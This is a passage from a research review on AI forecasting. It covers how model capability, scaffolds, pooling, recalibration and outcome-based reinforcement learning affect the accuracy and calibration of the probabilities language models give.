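Greater size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Neither had much effect on the straight-line forecasts. This is the best evidence in the study that capability itself contributes to the problem, but it comes from one family of models, and Meta's post-training combines several methods that the researchers couldn't separate.

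The pattern also appeared in real data. The correlation between the ECI and accuracy was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities before the 2008 crash, and −0.59 for prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers chose these cases because they knew the growth trend had broken, so the results don't show how often models would fail this way in ordinary use.

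The measles data, which cover 1,339 seasons from before the vaccine, are more representative. In these data, the correlation was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Lee and colleagues, who later used the same data, point out that even these cases were somewhat selected, because each season had to contain a large enough outbreak and each forecast started before the peak, which nobody could have known at the time. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

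Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation it made no difference, although models asked directly about the episodes recognised the crisis 46 times out of 48. In one Brazilian case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, set the idea aside, and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Failing to use relevant knowledge in a forecast is close to what people mean by poor judgment.

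### Why the November results differ

For quantities in FreeCiv, the later study by Lee and colleagues found a correlation of +0.59 between the ECI and accuracy, and the correlation was positive at every range. The two studies share three authors, but the November paper doesn't cite the May one, so any explanation for their different results has to come from comparing their designs.

The November forecasts extended to turn 210 and the May ones to turn 270. But the May correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210, so November's shorter range can't be the main reason the correlations differ.

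The questions are a better explanation. In May, the treasury showed the strongest reversal, and in 91% of games it fell by more than 40% from its peak. Without the treasury questions, the correlation at the longest range was −0.26 and no longer statistically significant. The November set had no questions about the future size of a treasury. Of its 300 questions about quantities, 240 concerned totals that can't normally fall, such as technologies known or cities captured. Merrill and colleagues had found positive correlations for technologies and for a civilisation's overall score, neither of which tends to collapse.

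Scoring may also have contributed. In June 2026 Lee and colleagues published an earlier version of the benchmark that continued each game only once, as the May study had done. A few unusual games could then affect every model's score, whereas 1,000 continuations average out such chance results. The models also differed in capability, with ECI values from 114 to 155 in the May study and above 154 for the eight most capable models in November. Newer models may handle growth better, but nobody has tested them on the May questions.

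The epidemics without vaccination are a more direct contrast. Their November correlation was +0.75, even though they also grow quickly and then fade. But here the models were told that they were forecasting a disease, how easily it spread, and that only 5,000 people could catch it. They also had to forecast only 20 or 40 days ahead. More capable models seem to use this kind of information well, but to go wrong when they have only a curve to extend.

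Both studies found that models usually expect too little growth. In November, 56% of FreeCiv outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles, when at most 25% should have. So the reversal in May probably depends on a limited set of questions where a few enormous overshoots outweigh many small improvements, and it doesn't show that capable models generally expect too much growth.

### Calibration and guessing

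The strategy game also helps explain why accuracy can rise slowly even when models are improving. On events of middling probability, more capable models were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and this ability had a correlation of 0.72 with the ECI. But every model's forecasts were too low on average (31% overall, against a true average of 50%), and this bias was almost unrelated to the ECI (−0.07). The bias affected the scores more than the ability did, so the overall correlation between scores and the ECI was only 0.18. Something close to refinement therefore rose with capability, but an important part of calibration did not. The bias was this large partly because Lee and colleagues chose questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly, which the models couldn't know.

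In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks, including those for calibration, measure something other than general capability. For 26 chat models, they combined 12 capability tests into the single score that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then correlated each safety benchmark with that score and counted a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was about 0.68, and a popular test of how well models satisfy users had a correlation of 0.79 with the combined score.

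Calibration was only weakly tied to capability, so a developer could not assume that a more capable model would be better calibrated and would have to measure calibration separately from accuracy. The result comes from models available in 2024, though, and a weak correlation could also mean that the measure is noisy. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Calibration also has limited value by itself, since the best-calibrated agent in Liptay and colleagues' work was the least accurate.

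Willingness to guess varies even more. In autumn 2026, the hallucination rates of leading models on Artificial Analysis's revised AA-Omniscience test ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these models are highly capable, so the difference probably comes mostly from how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty.

The test of knowledge about Micropolis shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Models could answer true, false or unknown. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so guessing raised the expected score only when a model was more than 67% sure. GPT-5 never answered "unknown" and got about 160 statements right and 46 wrong. The slightly less capable o3 got about 130 right and 17 wrong and answered "unknown" about 59 times, so it scored higher (0.47 against 0.33). By Artificial Analysis's definition, o3 guessed on about 22% of the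 statements it didn't answer correctly, and GPT-5 guessed on all of them. Among the most capable models, the rate was about 6% for Claude Fable and 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those rates are based on only the roughly 20 statements each model didn't answer correctly, and Claude Fable helped write the test.

Consistency, by contrast, seems to improve with capability. Lee and colleagues asked models the same FreeCiv question twice, adding only that the game had continued and that there was no new information. The average change in the forecast ranged from less than 0.1 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 8 points for Kimi K2, and models with higher ECI scores tended to change their forecasts less (a correlation of −0.75). Training seems to have helped people mainly by reducing this kind of noise, so the most capable models may have less to gain from it.

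### What differences between models can't show

Models with a higher ECI are usually newer, and their developers have changed the data, size, post-training and reasoning at once. Forecasting and coding could therefore rise together even if each depended on separate work, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. One would expect a correlation of 0.86 both in that world and in one where a single ability drives forecasting and coding.

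Statistical adjustments help only a little in isolating the effect of capability. When Merrill and colleagues adjusted for company, the reversal became stronger, and among ten OpenAI models the correlation was −0.80. This makes it unlikely that one company's practices caused the pattern, but successive OpenAI models differ in more than capability.

The same caution applies to results that suggest judgment can be trained separately from capability. Argon's low guessing rate shows that a highly capable model can guess rarely, but it doesn't show what Google did to achieve this or whether other abilities suffered. To find out, someone would have to change how one model handles uncertainty and measure its knowledge, forecasts and other abilities before and after.

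## Experiments that change how a model is used

The simplest such comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only how people use it. This tests the modest claim that judgment can improve without any change to the model.

Each treatment that psychologists gave to human forecasters has a rough counterpart in experiments on AI models. A training module corresponds to instructions in the prompt. A team corresponds to several runs of one model, or several different models, whose forecasts the researcher combines. A disposition such as open-mindedness corresponds to a habit of reasoning that the prompt or scaffold imposes, such as listing reasons why the forecast might be wrong.

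In some ways these experiments are cleaner than the ones on people. A model gets its instructions again with every question, so they can't be lost between questions. Researchers can also give a model a forecasting habit and then remove it, which nobody can do with a person's disposition. But runs of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, so they are more like one person answering several times than like a team.

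### Forecasting advice

Liptay and colleagues compared four models on Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a benchmark of 1,417 questions that date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of December. Their company, FutureSearch, had stored about 10,100 web pages for each question, so they could rerun an agent on the same evidence with a single change. With so many questions, they could detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

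The forecasting advice clearly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on ready-made research summaries, from 0.141 to 0.129, a gain of 0.012 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.018). Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with 3.1 Pro, with the same advice and summaries, gained 0.009 (0.002 to 0.016). The advice therefore helped about as much as the new version did, and because the intervals overlap, it isn't clear that it helped more.

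The paper doesn't split this gain into calibration and refinement. Gemini's calibration term without the advice was 0.012, exactly the size of the gain, so better calibration could explain the whole gain only if the advice made Gemini perfectly calibrated. Refinement therefore probably improved too.

The same advice didn't change Claude Opus 4.6's score, which stayed at 0.131 when the model did its own research. Opus may already reason in the recommended way, or advice may help an agent less when it can search. The two comparisons differ in both the model and the source of evidence, so they can't show which explanation is right.

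Advice has helped less in other experiments. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a bare request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions from ForecastBench without searching the web. The table shows some results from the main analysis, where a negative number means a better Brier score.

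| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed and explain why | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

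Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The gains from the two base-rate instructions were between 5% and 7% of the models' average score, close to the roughly 7% gain from training people who worked alone. A simpler analysis found the gains from these instructions significant, but it treated forecasts on the same question as independent. The experiment had only 100 questions, too few to settle whether such small gains are real.

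Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts on six models, including two that reason at length before answering. None clearly helped, and one written by experienced superforecasters worsened scores by 0.023. For that prompt, the models had to give odds, then new odds under several imagined conditions, and finally an overall estimate.

The models in these experiments had no current news, so they had little evidence to judge. When told to use Bayesian reasoning, they gave forecasts that averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 when simply asked for a forecast, although the instruction gave them no information to justify the added confidence. Gemini had detailed research summaries, which may be why advice helped it more.

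Weaker models may also have more to gain. In Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, a program that searched for better prompts significantly improved the forecasts of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. It helped the larger GPT-4.1 only moderately and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, not at all. But the program scored prompts by how well the forecasts agreed with human forecasters, rather than with outcomes. Metaculus (2026) reports that the optimised prompt for GPT-4.1 later did worse than the ordinary prompt on about 350 live questions.

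### Pooling and recalibration

Liptay and colleagues also built a system that forecast better than any single agent. It draws on several methods:

- averaging several runs;
- showing agents the forecasts for related questions;
- first asking about a longer period than the question covers;
- correcting biases that appear in the written rationales;
- recalibrating the result.

The table compares it with its strongest component and with a simple average of four runs (two by Opus and one each by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). The table covers the 1,367 questions that all of them answered.

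| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Average of four runs | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |

The best system led Opus by 0.011 (0.006 to 0.017). Better calibration accounts for 0.003 of this and better refinement for 0.006. The rest comes from rounding and from differences between forecasts within each group.

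Recalibration alone couldn't have closed the gap. Opus's calibration term was 0.005, so even a perfect correction would have lowered its score only to about 0.125. A real correction would lower it less, because it relies on past errors to predict future ones.

The simple average had the same refinement as the best system, so the more elaborate steps seem to have mainly improved calibration. Some of that improvement may not be real, since Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the system too closely to these questions.

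Averaging helps for a mathematical reason. On any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals

average squared error of the runs − average squared distance of the runs from their average.

Suppose two runs forecast 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each run is 0.1 away from the average forecast of 70%, so the second term is 0.01, and the squared error of the average forecast is 0.09. Whenever the runs disagree, the average forecast has a lower squared error than the runs do on average, though it may not beat the best run.

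The four runs in the table had an average Brier score of 0.138, so averaging their forecasts lowered the score by 0.013. Runs of a single model disagree less. When Opus forecast 200 difficult questions eight times each, its forecasts for a question typically had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Removing all that variation would lower the Brier score by roughly 0.08², or 0.006. Averaging also can't fix errors that every run shares. On 45% of those questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%, although some of the outcomes may have been unlikely.

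Larger groups aren't always better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* combined the top bots from a 2026 tournament into teams of different sizes. The top two together did better than the winner alone, and teams of up to about ten did similarly well. Accuracy declined in larger teams, presumably because the additional bots were weaker.

Human teams gained from discussion as well as from seeing each other's forecasts, but there is less evidence that discussion helps AI. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had a model read the reasoning from every run and search for more evidence where the runs disagreed, but a simple average of the runs' forecasts was more accurate. Metaculus also found little or no benefit from giving runs different personalities, though its tests were small.

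Averaging forecasts can give too little weight to the best argument. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One run concluded that the site used old, static map images that would take years to update, and gave 28%. The other four missed this, and the average was 57%. The site didn't make the change. On a human team, a person who noticed the static images could have told the others.

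Recalibration usually takes the form of Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). With a = 0 and b = 0.63, a forecast of 90% becomes 80% and a forecast of 10% becomes 20%. This is the correction the overconfident forecaster in the introductory example needed.

Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved its bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from early 2025. Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Kimi K2.5 gained slightly in preliminary tests. The difference makes sense if some models are already well calibrated.

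Recalibration is so easy that it can distort comparisons with people. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their system had beaten the human crowd on 177 questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. Without Platt scaling the system scored 0.0999, and they hadn't applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

### Habits of reasoning

Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles by how prominent they were in each written rationale, to see how the best system reasoned differently. The table shows how often some of the principles ranked in the top three. A pre-mortem means imagining that the forecast has turned out wrong and asking why.

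| Principle | Best system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre- and post-mortems | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Other perspectives | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Wildcards | 3% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Comparison classes | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |

Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters are more aware of what they don't know. But they designed a structure for the best system's rationales, while the single agents wrote freely. A template with a section on how the forecast might fail would produce much the same table, even if the section didn't improve the forecast.

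The grading also relied on a single AI model that read only the final rationales, which may leave out much of what the agents did. Human experts judged the comparison unrealistic for two of the ten principles, searching for information and updating. Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment tested pre-mortems more directly, and the gain (0.008) wasn't statistically significant.

A single rationale may also be a poor guide to what a forecast depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, ran models repeatedly on the same question and looked for factual disagreements between runs that could have changed the conclusion. When asked to name these points in advance, the models matched the actual disagreements less often than randomly shuffled labels did. In a test on basketball games, five runs revealed only 61% of the points that nine runs did. Most of the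 models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

Liptay and colleagues also had expert human forecasters read Opus's work on 130 questions where it had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the best system. The experts still thought most of the forecasts were good, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Opus often misjudged what political and business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they had said.

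One question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would call a new national strike lasting at least a week before the end of 2025. The union called no such strike, but Opus had put the probability at 72%, relying on the union president's threat that the next strike would be "total". Opus gave too little weight to his statement, at the same press conference, that the union would meet again before deciding. The best system estimated 30%, based on progress in the negotiations, the union's habit of allowing a grace period, and the approaching Christmas holidays.

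Another was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on the circular economy (reusing materials and reducing waste). Opus estimated a 30% chance, because the house had repeatedly scheduled a vote without holding one. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill, and the house passed it 12 days before the summit opened. Opus's research was at fault, because none of its 17 searches mentioned the summit. A second run found the summit but still estimated only 35%, which was a failure of judgment.

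The Brazilian case shows how advice to use base rates can backfire. One recurring error the experts listed was sticking too closely to a base rate, even after something had disrupted the process behind it. But they reviewed only questions where Opus did badly, so they couldn't say how often the same habit had helped.

A scaffold can also change how an agent keeps track of evidence. Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) makes the agent keep a short record of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and rewrite it after every search. Murphy compared agents with and without this record on 400 ForecastBench questions, averaging five runs each time. Scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and constant forecasts of 50% score 50.

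| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

Nearly all the gains came from questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 78.9 to 84.2, equivalent to a fall in Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025. The prompt included the crowd's current forecast, which would have scored 81.5 by itself, so without the record Gemini did worse than if it had copied that forecast.

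The record also made Gemini more consistent, cutting the standard deviation between runs on these questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. But averaging five runs had already removed most of that variation, so greater consistency explains only a small part of the gain. Murphy does not identify the cause. The record may have discouraged the agent from departing from the crowd's forecast on weak evidence, or helped it search better.

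Despite its name, BLF doesn't calculate with Bayes' rule, and a version that did was less accurate. After each search, a model scored from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and if it were not (r₀). The forecast then followed from

final log-odds = initial log-odds + α × sum of log((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)).

Suppose the starting probability is 50% and one search gets scores of 8 and 3. With α = 1, the forecast rises to 71%. But several articles may repeat the same fact, so adding up their scores would count it more than once. A smaller α reduces this double counting. With α = 0.35, the forecast rises only to 58%.

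On 80 questions with the same evidence, the ordinary record scored 70.4 and the best version of the formula scored 65.7, even though Murphy had chosen α to suit those questions. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. This fits the poor results from prompts that asked for Bayesian reasoning. The result of Bayes' rule is only as good as its inputs, and models may be worse at scoring pieces of evidence separately than at judging them together.

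Surveys of people who build forecasting bots haven't consistently shown which habits work. Among prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those whose bots explicitly calculated base rates tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38), as did those who capped extreme forecasts (0.48). Metaculus's *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, which covered the following spring and included non-winners, found correlations of only 0.02 and −0.03. None of the 33 features it tested was significantly related to score after correction for multiple comparisons.

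### What a scaffold is worth in months

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. Its tournaments use peer scores, which compare the probability a bot assigned to the actual outcome with those its rivals assigned. A lead of 8 points means the bot assigned the outcome about 8% more probability, for instance 54% instead of 50%.

In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. The best models' scores with a fixed, simple prompt had been rising by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the lead equals 6 to 12 months of improvement, with a midpoint of about nine.

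This calculation is rough, and it probably overstates what a typical good scaffold adds. The five bots were the best of a large field, so some of their lead was probably luck. The lead and the monthly gain also come from different sets of questions and rivals. But the baseline already received a news summary and combined five forecasts, so the estimate leaves out what those simple steps added.

Prize winners in that tournament also used more computing, averaging about 28 model calls per question compared with 7 for other bots. More computing can help a great deal even without an elaborate scaffold. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 gained 6.8 points, equivalent to between seven and eight months by the same arithmetic.

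BTF-2 gives a similar result. The best system beat Opus by 0.011, and the Forecasting Research Institute had estimated that leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench. At that rate, the lead equals about eight months of improvement. However, the two benchmarks use different questions, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that general models were "only about six months behind" specialised forecasting systems, but he gave no calculation. His figure is within Metaculus's range. However, it may also include what companies gain from training their own models, so the fall from nine months to six doesn't show that scaffolds have become less valuable.

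In tournaments, good scaffolds have helped even weak models. Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes a hobbyist's bot that came 8th in early 2025 using only GPT-4o and its smaller version, while Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot came 44th. But a simple bot with a better model, OpenAI's o1, won. By spring 2026 the best simple bot came only 18th of 173, which Metaculus attributes to the other bots' better scaffolds. The simple bot's older model may also be partly responsible, since it ran on GPT-5.1 while many of its rivals had moved to GPT-5.4.

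The value of a scaffold also depends on the model inside it. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), FutureSearch ran the same models with the same prompts in its own scaffold and in the agent software of each model's developer. It tested them on BTF-3, which succeeds BTF-2 and adds questions about quantities. GPT-5.5 did better by 0.009 in its developer's software, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant difference at high reasoning effort. At maximum effort it did worse by 0.007 in its developer's software, mainly because of larger misses on questions 60 days ahead.

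Better models may be reducing the advantage of pooling. On an earlier set of 1,907 questions, FutureSearch's system led Opus 4.8, the best single agent tested by then, by 0.010. On a larger set of 2,386 questions, FutureSearch (2026) reports a score of 0.116 for its system and 0.120 for the newer Claude Opus 5, a lead of 0.005 before rounding. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 0.011, so switching to the newer model gained more than twice as much as adding pooling to it. The system's forecasts include runs by Opus 5, so the scaffold still improved on the model alone.

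The comparison may make Opus 5 look better than it is, because its training data extended to May 2026 and the questions date from late April and May. FutureSearch found no sign that it had learned the outcomes. It recalled none of five major events from May, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models. But its training data may have included more of the spring's news, which could have helped it search.

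FutureSearch sells access to its system but doesn't publish how it works, so outsiders can't remove one step at a time to see which steps still help with newer models.

### Would the same scaffold help with other tasks?

None of these studies tested whether its forecasting scaffold also improved coding, mathematics or scientific work. A scaffold doesn't change the model's own abilities, but one that improved performance on every kind of task would not improve judgment alone.

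Recalibration is the part most specific to judgment, because it changes only the probabilities a model states and can't help it write a better program. But it helps little if the model is already well calibrated, as Opus 4.6 is. Forecasting advice is also fairly specific to judgment, although advice about leaders' incentives would also help someone plan a takeover or a negotiation.

The other parts apply more widely. A developer can't average programs like probabilities, but on tasks with a single right answer can run a model several times and take the most common answer. A structured record of evidence should help with any long investigation, since Murphy designed it partly for agents that lose track as their working text grows. Higher reasoning effort improves many kinds of work.

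Research tools carry over between forecasting and other tasks. FutureSearch had tuned the scaffold for the BTF-2 agents on Deep Research Bench, a set of web-research tasks that aren't forecasting questions. Opus 4.6 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark (0.553 against 0.478), and also on BTF-2 when both did their own research. A scaffold that finds better evidence about an election would probably also find better evidence about a chemical process.

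Improving judgment alone is difficult because recalibration, the most specific method, can't raise refinement, while pooling and better research can raise it but probably help with other work too. Researchers could measure this overlap by removing one part of a scaffold at a time and testing the same model on forecasting, web research and coding.

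## Experiments that train the model to forecast

Unlike a scaffold, training changes the model itself, so it may improve judgment more deeply but may also change abilities unrelated to forecasting. The main method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many forecasting questions and its developers reward each forecast according to what happened.

### How outcomes train a model

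A language model's training data end at some date, and the model knows nothing of later events. Developers can therefore use events from the following months as practice questions, without waiting for anything to happen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model in five steps:

1. Choose a date, set aside all news published after it, and use the earlier news to write a yes-or-no question about something that should resolve later.
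2. Give the model the question and the earlier news, and have it reason and state a probability four separate times.
3. Have a second model, which can read the later news, determine the outcome. Discard questions with no clear answer.
4. Score each of the four forecasts against the outcome.
5. Subtract the group's average score from each score. Then adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the reasoning behind above-average forecasts and less likely to produce the rest.

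Researchers call the comparison in the last step group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It stops the model from being rewarded just for getting an easy question.

Suppose the four forecasts are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the score is the Brier score, negated so that higher is better. If the event happens, the scores are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, and training reinforces the 90% forecast most because it scores 0.145 above the average of the four. If the event doesn't happen, training discourages that forecast more strongly because it scores 0.355 below the average. When such events happen 70% of the time, these effects nearly cancel out for the 90% forecast, at −0.005 on average, while the 70% forecast gains 0.035, the most of the four. Training on a single outcome therefore often reinforces the wrong forecast, but training on many outcomes favours the right probability.

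The method fails if the question gives away the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one model write questions from news articles and another check them. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks still revealed the answer. Training on the questions without removing these leaks made the model forecast worse, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers instead of weighing evidence.

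### Why the score rewards honest probabilities

If an event has a true probability q and the model states the probability p, its expected reward is the expected Brier score with a minus sign:

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the honest forecast p = q maximizes the expected reward. The slope of the expected reward is 2(q − p), so training pushes a forecast up when it is too low and down when it is too high, and the push is stronger the further off the forecast is.

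Turtel and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its expected value is also highest at p = q, but the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so they kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

A reward for correct answers alone has no such effect. If the model earns one point whenever the outcome it considers more likely occurs, and that outcome is 70% likely, forecasts of 51% and 99% both earn 0.7 points on average, so the reward does not discourage overconfidence.

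Chandak and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model gives one answer and the probability p that it is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one scores −p², so a probability of 0% always scores zero. When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its average score was negative, so it would have scored higher by giving every answer a probability of 0%.

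Rewarding only the Brier score caused a different problem. If an answer has a true chance r of being right, its expected score is

r(2p − p²) − (1 − r)p² = r² − (p − r)².

The honest forecast p = r is again the best, but its expected reward is only r². On a hard question, finding an answer with a 15% chance of being right instead of a 5% chance raises the expected reward by just 0.02, so the reward does little to encourage the model to look for better answers. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained this way answered "Unknown" and gave a probability near zero in about 40% of its attempts.

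They solved this by adding one point for a right answer. The better guess now gains 0.12 instead of 0.02, and the model still scores best by stating its honest probability, because the extra point doesn't depend on the probability it states. The share of attempts answered "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Accuracy rose, and the Brier score on their validation questions was as good as with the Brier reward alone.

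This kind of reward can also be used outside forecasting. Chandak and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues had already used an equivalent one for short-answer questions in other fields. It would also suit mathematics, because it only requires an answer that can be checked. The formula would be the same, with r as the chance that the model has solved the problem, though the uncertainty would be about the model's own work rather than the world.

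### A standard step that makes models overconfident

Even a proper score can train a model to misstate probabilities. GRPO normally divides each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which keeps updates similar in size across questions. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically why this division distorts forecasts.

Suppose an event is 80% likely and a group of forecasts consists of 75%, 80% and 85%. If the event happens, the Brier scores differ by at most 0.04. If it doesn't, they differ by up to 0.16. The larger differences compensate for how rarely the event fails to happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences about the same size in both cases, so the rarer outcome loses three quarters of its relative weight.

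For a large group, Ye and colleagues found that the updates then push the model towards a different target. If outcome k has true probability q(k), and the scores have standard deviation σ(k) when k occurs, the new target is proportional to

q(k) / σ(k).

(The full formula adds a small constant to σ(k) to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example, the two outcomes have weights of 0.8 / 1 and 0.2 / 4, so the target is 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94%. Once the forecasts reach that target, the imbalance is larger, and the next target is about 98%.

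With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between the options. In the experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division, once with a Brier reward and once with a logarithmic one. With both rewards, the division gradually made the probabilities worse, mainly by harming calibration. The model still picked the right outcome about as often, so tracking accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

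The distortion also shows how easily calibration can change on its own. One line in the training procedure made the model much more overconfident without noticeably changing how well it identified the most likely outcome.

Earlier researchers had left the step out for practical reasons. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the accuracy of leading models and was better calibrated.

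### Small models that overtake larger ones

*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. It then tested the model on forecasts from February 2025 onwards. One test set had 500 questions from the same automatic process, and the other had 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, without squaring. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

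| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error | Brier, automatic questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and 19% on the other questions. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family that is seven times larger. This is some of the best evidence that judgment can improve faster than other abilities, because training on a few thousand news questions is unlikely to have made the smaller model better at everything.

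However, the untrained model was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. It was also badly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.218. The calibration term in its Brier score was therefore at least 0.218², or 0.047, because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. Perfectly recalibrating its forecasts, without any training, would have lowered its score on Metaculus to roughly 0.200 or less, achieving at least 70% of the improvement that came with training. The paper compares the trained model with repeated forecasts and with a larger model, but not with a recalibrated copy of the original, so it doesn't show how much refinement improved.

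Chandak and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on many more questions. From about 248,000 articles published by five news outlets between June 2023 and April 2025, they drew some 745,000 candidate questions and kept 52,183. They added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. During training, they gave the model up to five excerpts per question from articles published at least a month before the answer came out. Making the training set cost about $2,200, and the final training run took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

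The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, answered 302 open-ended questions from five other outlets, covering May to August 2025. It got 33% right and had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate still.

What the model learned depended on the kind of question it trained on. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy on other open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the Brier score (higher is better here) from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market raised the Brier score on those open-ended questions only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions also didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. If the model had learned to weigh evidence better in general, its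 gains should have carried over more from one kind of question to the other. Part of what it learned was probably how to assign probabilities to a particular kind of answer.

A test of coherence gave a similarly mixed result. Chandak and colleagues asked the model related questions about events up to 2028 and checked whether its probabilities were consistent with each other. Overall, violations fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. The model became much better at keeping the probability of "A and B" consistent with those of A and B. But its violations of a simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rose by 46% and 37%.

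### Training the research as well

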